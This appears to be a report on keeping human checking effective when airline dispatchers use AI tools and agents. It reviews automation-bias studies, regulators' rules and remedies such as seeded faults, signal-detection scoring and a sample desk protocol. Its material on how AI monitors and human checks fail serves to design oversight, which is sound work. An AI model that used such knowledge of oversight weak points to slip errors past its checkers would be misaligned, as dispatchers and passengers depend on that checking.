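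Agents make checking slower as well as harder. After Boston closes, an agent might read the notices, choose Albany, recalculate the fuel, find another aircraft for the evening departure, assign a crew and draft the messages. If each of these six steps is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, the whole sequence is right 94% of the time (0.99^6), so about one in 17 contains an error. If each step takes two minutes to check, checking all six takes 12 minutes, which is as long as some dispatchers at the airline Huang and colleagues studied had for all their work on a flight. Reading a one-page summary instead takes perhaps a minute. An early mistake also carries through to the later steps, so a proposal can be internally consistent but wrong, as when a fuel plan uses an outdated weight.

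These are reasons to design the review carefully, but they do not show that agents make flights less safe. An agent can read every notice for 40 flights without getting bored. It might also point out that Boston and Providence are both on the coast, which a tired dispatcher could miss. An airline could measure whether a dispatcher and an agent together catch more than a dispatcher alone, but none of the airlines or suppliers above has published such a measurement.

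### A dispatcher's view

Jamil Akhtar is a licensed dispatcher and flight operations supervisor at Qatar Aviation Services in Doha. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Airline Operational Control Centers*, Akhtar compares traditional and AI-assisted dispatch on eight criteria, including planning time, fuel, delays and situational awareness. The paper is conceptual and its ranges are illustrative. Akhtar did not test any software or observe any dispatchers for it.

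Akhtar expects AI to save preparation time and to make decisions more consistent between dispatchers, partly by scoring risks the same way on every flight. Akhtar's main worry, a familiar one, is about flights that the software fails to flag. Akhtar argues that manual review, though slow, gives all flights fairly similar scrutiny. This may overstate how even manual review is, since the dispatchers in Munro and Mogford's study checked less when they were busy, even without such software. But software that directs attention would probably make scrutiny less even.

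Akhtar illustrates this with a flight from Doha to South Asia during the monsoon. An AI tool could give the dispatcher a weather summary, a fuel figure based on past monsoon flights and an estimate of possible holding time. If nobody has tested the tool on that destination in that season, a confident but wrong prediction could lead the dispatcher to look less closely than before. Akhtar therefore wants airlines to validate predictions for each route and season. That is good advice for a busy route, but a route with two flights a week has only about 35 flights in a four-month monsoon, too few to reveal a rare error.

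Akhtar also predicts that dispatchers will make little use of tools outside their main planning display. Alaska is a partial counterexample, because its dispatchers used a good share of the routes Flyways suggested even though they opened it in a separate browser tab and copied the routes across. Integrating such tools into the main display would save time and prevent copying mistakes. It would also remove the need for a dispatcher to act before the advice takes effect.

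Akhtar also raises a longer-term problem that the skill tests did not cover. Experienced dispatchers learned to recognise trouble by handling thousands of routine cases. If AI takes over most of these cases, new dispatchers may never acquire the judgement needed to check it. Akhtar has no data on this, and the effect would take years to appear.

Akhtar argues that dispatchers' legal authority limits how much airlines can delegate to AI, whatever the technology can do. This is right for US scheduled flights, where a dispatcher must agree to the release, but the argument is weaker where the law does not require a dispatcher. The captain must still accept the plan there, but the airline could automate much of the work on the ground. Akhtar also notes a lack of standards for recording AI advice and the dispatcher's response to it. Without such records, investigators could find it as hard to explain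 why a dispatcher followed a recommendation as they did to explain why Avianca's dispatcher kept Boston as the alternate.

### What regulators ask of AI in this role

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it leaves to people. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, Level 1 systems assist a person by presenting information or supporting a decision. Level 2 systems can also carry out actions at a person's direction or under their supervision. Level 3 systems act more independently, and the guidance does not yet set detailed objectives for them. Flyways as Alaska Airlines described it in 2021 would be Level 1. An AI agent that changed crew assignments unless a controller objected would be at least Level 2.

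Under the guidance, developers should define the conditions in which a system should work, show that the training data covers them, and give users explanations suited to their task. For a dispatch tool, defining those conditions would address Akhtar's monsoon example. In November 2025, EASA proposed turning this approach into detailed specifications for Level 1 and Level 2 systems, with a second proposal to apply them to particular areas of aviation. The first proposal concentrated on systems trained for defined tasks, so it fits a route predictor better than a general-purpose language model.

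The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets out principles, not requirements. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, and treating it as a tool that people remain responsible for. It also distinguishes AI that stays fixed after training from AI that keeps learning in use. An airline can test a fixed version before dispatchers see it, but if a route tool kept learning from the suggestions they rejected, earlier tests would not fully cover its current advice.

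Neither document specifies how often a dispatcher must check an AI recommendation. Both matter most when a developer needs a regulator's approval, and Alaska's account of Flyways shows how a tool can avoid needing it. An airline using such a tool must still manage the risk through its own safety management system, but it largely decides what evidence to collect on how well dispatchers check the tool's recommendations.

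The EU's AI Act probably does not fill this gap. Article 14 requires that people can oversee high-risk AI systems effectively, and it specifically mentions automation bias. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard its output and stop it. Ordinary dispatch tools, however, probably do not count as high-risk under the Act. Its list of critical infrastructure includes road traffic and electricity but not airline operations, and its entry for aviation products concerns drones. EU lawmakers must also take the Act's requirements into account in future rules on aircraft design, air traffic management and drones, but this duty does not extend to rules on airline operations, which cover operational control.

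Crew software is a possible exception. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it allocates work based on people's behaviour or personal traits, or monitors and evaluates their performance. This could include an agent that assigned trips according to a pilot's past reliability, or an AI system that scored dispatchers on how carefully they checked their flight plans. It probably would not include an agent that only checks legal rest hours and qualifications. The Act may therefore regulate software that monitors dispatchers more strictly than software that advises them on flights.

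## Measures to keep human checking effective

A dispatcher may approve a bad alternate airport because of misplaced trust in the software, lack of time, or an out-of-date forecast. These causes call for different remedies. Researchers have tested several of these remedies, mostly on students over a few hours. None of the experiments below involved dispatchers.

### Training with software that fails

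People learn more from seeing automation fail than from hearing that it might, as Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008). They had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All the students were warned that the aid could fail, and one group also saw it miss two of the ten faults during training.

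In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% also missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults. The groups were small, since the percentages fit 8 students out of 10 and 2 out of 11, but a gap this large would rarely occur by chance. When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, 22% of the warned group missed it too, almost matching the other group, so they had apparently learned as much from one real failure as the others had from the training.

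The training did not help students reject wrong advice. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, in roughly equal numbers from both groups. About a fifth of the students who followed it had looked up every reading they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, false diagnoses during training made students check later diagnoses more carefully, but did not make them monitor the system more closely when the aid gave no diagnosis.

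Dispatchers would therefore need to practise with both kinds of failure, such as a closure at Boston that raises no alert and a proposed plan that uses Providence on a foggy day. An hour of such cases every quarter would take 100 dispatchers 400 hours a year, or $40,000 at the earlier figure of $100 an hour, plus the cost of writing the cases. The students took their test in the same session as the training, so it is unknown whether an hour a quarter is enough.

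A short briefing is one inexpensive measure. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a test of three kinds of instruction on 144 students. A computer gave each student six wrong recommendations.

| Instruction | Wrong recommendations followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could verify the advice | 3.84 |
| They must verify the advice | 3.31 |
| They must verify it, with an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

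Students who heard the explanation followed wrong advice about a third less often, but they still followed it 43% of the time. The explanation did not help them notice events the computer failed to announce. Adding the word "Verify" to each recommendation had no measurable effect, so an airline should not count an on-screen reminder as a safeguard.

### Returning the task to the person

Handing an automated task back to a person for a while makes them look at it again and may correct an overestimate of the automation's reliability. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested this in a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment. All the groups caught few automation failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine monitoring themselves for ten minutes. After the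 software took over again, these participants caught significantly more failures than those who had never had the task back.

Returning the task to everyone worked about as well as returning it only to people who were monitoring badly. More elaborate triggers have done less well. In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues switched a tracking task between person and computer according to students' brain activity, and found no significant improvement in performance. In a second experiment, students who had to turn on the automation themselves reported a higher workload and managed resources less well.

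Frequent switching between manual and automated control does not seem to do lasting harm to performance. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, alternated the two every ten minutes and found no sustained drop in performance when people took a task back. But the study had only six people for each automated task, too few to reveal a small drop.

In the 1996 experiment, people did the task themselves for ten minutes out of 90. The same proportion of a nine-hour dispatch shift would be an hour, which few dispatchers could spare. An airline could more easily have each dispatcher choose the alternate airport and estimate the fuel for one flight per shift, at a quiet time, before opening the software's plan. This is much less manual work than the amount that was effective in the experiment, so the airline would have to test whether it helps.

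### Asking dispatchers to explain their decisions

US dispatchers are already legally responsible for every flight release, so reminding them of their responsibility may add little. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, distinguishes responsibility, an obligation set in advance, from accountability, being ready to explain what one did. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer automation errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

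Results for professionals are less encouraging. In the simulator study with the false engine fire, reported in *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable, but this did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they *felt* accountable double-checked more. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for both students and commercial pilots, along with fewer errors. But careful people may be more inclined to feel accountable, in which case an airline could not create the effect by announcing a policy. In recruitment, stressing users' responsibility for the final decision also did not help, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*.

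A dispatch supervisor could pick one of each dispatcher's plans at random every week and ask the dispatcher to explain the alternate airport and the fuel load. If each review took both people five minutes, the reviews would take about 17 staff hours a week at an airline with 100 dispatchers. The supervisor should include flights that went well, because a dispatcher who has to explain only bad outcomes learns little about whether the checking was adequate. Wilkins notes that nobody knows how long the effects of accountability last.

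### Deciding before seeing the advice

The pilots and dispatchers in the flight-planning experiments sometimes judged a storm differently once the computer had proposed a route. Stephanie Guerlain, Philip Smith and colleagues instead had their software let the person work out an answer first and comment only when it detected a problem. They tested it with hospital laboratory staff who identify antibodies in patients' blood, and reported in 1999 that staff made fewer errors with the software's criticism than without it.

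For Flight 482, the dispatcher would enter Providence or Albany, and the software would flag anything that broke a rule. This keeps the dispatcher thinking about what could close each airport. But if the software has no rule about sea fog, a dispatcher who enters Providence and sees no warning may feel reassured. The software should therefore list what it has checked.

A simpler measure is just to delay the advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested 199 people who were choosing ingredient substitutions for meals with an AI's help. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. These steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

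An airline could expect similar complaints from its dispatchers, with better reason, because they have flights waiting. If choosing an alternate airport unaided takes two minutes, a dispatcher would spend 80 minutes a shift doing it for all 40 flights, but 16 minutes doing it for only the 8 riskier ones.

### Seeded faults

Airport X-ray machines can insert pictures of weapons into images of real bags and then give the screener feedback on whether he or she found them. This makes threats seem less rare and provides a continuous measure of detection.

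People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wolfe's group later found a similar effect in newly trained airport screeners. It also found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, improved people's later search for rare ones. These findings support the reasoning behind showing screeners fictional weapons, but do not establish that the practice helps them find more real ones, because airports do not know how many real weapons get through.

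Real flaws are also rare in dispatch, with one every 12.5 shifts in the earlier example. Adding one seeded fault every five shifts would bring the total to one every 3.6 shifts. The seeded faults should be based on past errors, such as an outdated weight or a coastal alternate, or dispatchers will learn to recognise the tests instead of the errors.

A fault seeded in a real flight plan to test a dispatcher could cause harm if the plan were released uncorrected. The software would have to block the release of any plan with a seeded fault, reveal the fault when the dispatcher tried to send the plan, and restore the correct version. The airline should not hide alerts for real aircraft in flight. To test whether dispatchers notice a problem without an alert, it could add a fictional flight to their list and hide the alert for that flight.

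The score also has to count false alarms. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, propose a standard measure from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of faults flagged) − z(share of sound plans flagged),

where z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. Suppose one dispatcher flags 80% of faulty plans and 5% of sound ones, while another flags 90% and 20%. The first scores 0.84 + 1.64 = 2.48 and the second 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. The second finds more faults but is worse at telling faulty plans from sound ones.

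Gan and Gan calculate that a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases leaves a standard error of about 0.25 in each score, so it could not reliably distinguish these two dispatchers. With one seeded fault every five shifts, a dispatcher working 200 shifts a year would need two and a half years to reach 100 faulty cases. The results are therefore more useful for judging a desk or a procedure than for ranking individual dispatchers.

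### Different data for the second check

A second reader helps far more when working from different data than when reading the same plan, as the earlier calculation for a dispatcher and captain showed. The airline would have to pay for the additional data, such as a second supplier's forecast, and for the time staff spend on disagreements, many of which would turn out to be harmless.

A second AI model may be less independent than it looks. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between larger models from different companies. Two models that both approve Providence may therefore be making the same mistake. Tan prefers fixed, repeatable checks for any requirement that can be stated exactly. One such check, which needs no AI, is to compare the planned weight with the load planners' figure.

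Fixed checks also have a limit, which Tan describes as the gap between a requirement and the rule that stands in for it. Software can test whether the forecast for Providence meets the legal minimum for an alternate, but the dispatcher needs an airport that will still be open when Boston is closed. Providence could meet the minimum every time and still be closed when Boston is.

### Practice by hand

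In January 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in both normal operations and training, according to Gan and Gan. It had seen more manual handling errors and reasoned that continuous use of automation does not reinforce manual flying skills. In 2016 the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had no process for ensuring that pilots trained to use and monitor automation also maintained those skills. The FAA was also not well placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand.

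US rules for nuclear reactor operators are stricter. To keep an active licence, operators must work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts in the role every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning. Operators also take a test every year and practise specified emergencies.

An equivalent rule for dispatchers would have to count plans built by hand instead of shifts worked. It would need to name the tasks, such as planning fuel and choosing an alternate, and set a minimum number. It would also need to require a record of each one and test the result. A dispatcher who failed would practise under supervision.

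Dispatchers could do this without putting a flight at risk by planning a departure that the software has already planned and comparing the two plans. If each exercise took half an hour, doing one a month would take 600 hours a year at an airline with 100 dispatchers and cost $60,000. Monthly practice may not be enough, since alternating practice did little to preserve accuracy among the students who planned flights with a slide rule. The annual test would show whether it is enough, which is a good reason to require the test as well as the practice.

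### What the 2026 papers measured

Gan and Gan explain why an organisation might let its skills decline even if it understands the risk. While an automated checker works well, extra human skill prevents few additional errors, so the organisation saves money by paying for less practice. They simulated organisations that differed only in the quality of their checker:

| Automated checker | Errors caught while it works | Errors caught when it first fails | After ten periods of retraining |
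|---|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation that used assumed costs and rates of forgetting. In that simulation, the organisation with the best checker still missed fewer errors overall (8.8%, compared with 15.0%) because its checker was usually working.

Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation must hold in reserve if retraining takes time. If people need capability K, keep a share q of it from one period to the next, and receive no useful training until period L, they must start with

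K / q^(L−1).

If dispatchers lose 10% of their skill per period and wait four periods for training, they need a starting skill of K / 0.9³, or 37% more than the minimum. This calculation would matter if a cyberattack disabled an airline's planning system for months. It matters much less in an outage of 20 minutes or eight hours, because dispatchers forget little and no training can arrive in that time, so they must already have enough skill on the day.

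Another result from the model is more useful in a short outage. When the organisation with the best checker accepted false alarms on 20% of sound cases instead of 5%, its detection rate at the start of a failure rose from 21.5% to 50.6%. Dispatchers could do the equivalent by holding any flight that looked doubtful, which would cause delays but require no extra skill.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing oversight into layers. In an airline, the dispatcher would correct individual plans, an analyst would look for patterns across thousands of them, and a compliance officer would enforce the rules. The paper also warns against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. The warning applies to the earlier incident, in which a director of operations overruled three dispatchers who had asked to hold departures.

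| Paper | What it measured | What it modelled or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Gan and Gan | No new measurements of people | Skill levels, detection during failures, and tests with seeded errors |
| Gaube and colleagues | No measured effect of the framework | Layers of oversight and a template for documenting them |
| Tan | One engineering case, in which an AI-written design program passed 23 fixed checks | A procedure for deciding where AI may take part and who or what accepts its work |

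The closest measurement that Gan and Gan cite comes from medicine. After several clinics introduced AI to help doctors find growths during colonoscopy, doctors found growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

### The case for relying less on people

An airline could reasonably spend its money on better software instead of on human checking, because people check badly when faults are rare and most of the remedies above reduce errors but still leave many. An imperfect aid can also improve the total result. In Skitka's experiment, students with the computer responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events overall, compared with 84 for students without it.

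Suppose an airline produces a million plans, 2,000 of them flawed, and its dispatchers catch 80% of the flawed plans, missing 400. If a new automated cross-check catches 1,400 of the flawed plans before a dispatcher sees them, 600 remain. Dispatchers who still catch 80% of these miss 120. Even if they become less careful and catch only half, they miss 300, which is fewer than the original 400. Their detection rate would have to fall below a third for more flawed plans to get through than before.

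This strongly supports automating every comparison that software can make reliably, but it gives less support for removing the dispatcher's check. The cross-check could not detect the 600 remaining flaws, so they probably include more cases like the coastal fog, where the rule and the real requirement differ. Someone also has to act when a feed freezes, two sources disagree, or the planning system goes down with 20 flights in the air. Better automation can make these events rarer, but the person who handles them will then have had less practice.

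### A protocol for one desk

The following protocol is for a desk that handles 40 flights per nine-hour shift, with two shifts a day. Its numbers are starting values for a trial. The riskier flights are those with fog, storms, late weight changes or an unfamiliar airport.

| Check | How often | Minutes per shift |
|---|---|---|
| Software compares the weight with the load planners' figure, checks the age of the weather data, and highlights any change to an approved plan | Every flight, after every change | None unless it finds a problem |
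| Dispatcher compares the fuel with a rough estimate and reads the alternate | Every flight | 20 |
| Dispatcher chooses the alternate before seeing the software's choice, then checks the whole plan | The 8 riskier flights | 40 |
| Dispatcher checks the whole plan | 2 of the other 32, chosen at random | 6 |
| Dispatcher opens a flight with no alert and compares its weather with the original source | One every half hour | 18 |

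The checks take 84 minutes in total. A full check of all 40 plans would take 120 minutes, not counting time spent monitoring flights in the air. The half-hourly check would quickly reveal a frozen weather feed, because the feed serves every flight, but it would be much less likely to reveal an alert threshold set wrongly for a single aircraft. On a stormy day, whoever is working the desk should pass flights to a colleague once more than 12 of them are riskier, because checking those alone would take over an hour.

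The airline seeds one fault every five shifts on average, at unpredictable times and never during a major disruption. The faults are meant to improve the procedure, and dispatchers should know that nobody will punish them for missing one. Each dispatcher also builds one plan by hand every month, away from the desk.

The desk works about 180 shifts a quarter and receives 36 seeded faults. If dispatchers meet the target of catching 80% of them, they should miss about seven. At that catch rate, they would miss 12 or more in only about 4% of quarters. If their true catch rate had fallen to 60%, they would miss 12 or more in over 80% of quarters.

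| Result in a quarter | Change |
|---|---|
| Dispatchers miss 12 or more of the 36 seeded faults | Examine the logs and change the workload, training or display |
| The random sample of 360 ordinary plans contains two or more serious flaws | Check every plan fully until someone finds the cause |
| The software misses a seeded fault that it was built to catch | Make that comparison by hand until the software passes a new test |
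| Dispatchers skip the checks on riskier flights in more than 10% of shifts | Give the desk fewer flights |

If a random sample of 360 plans from one desk contained no flaws, the airline could infer only that the flaw rate was below about one in 120. To confirm the earlier example's rate of one in 1,600 for ordinary flights, the airline would have to combine a quarter's results from 14 desks.

When dispatchers miss too many seeded faults, the logs should help the airline choose a remedy. If the dispatchers never opened the forecasts for Boston and Providence, the desk may have too many flights, or they may trust the software too much. If they opened both forecasts and still accepted Providence, giving them fewer flights would probably not help, and the airline should train them on coastal fog.
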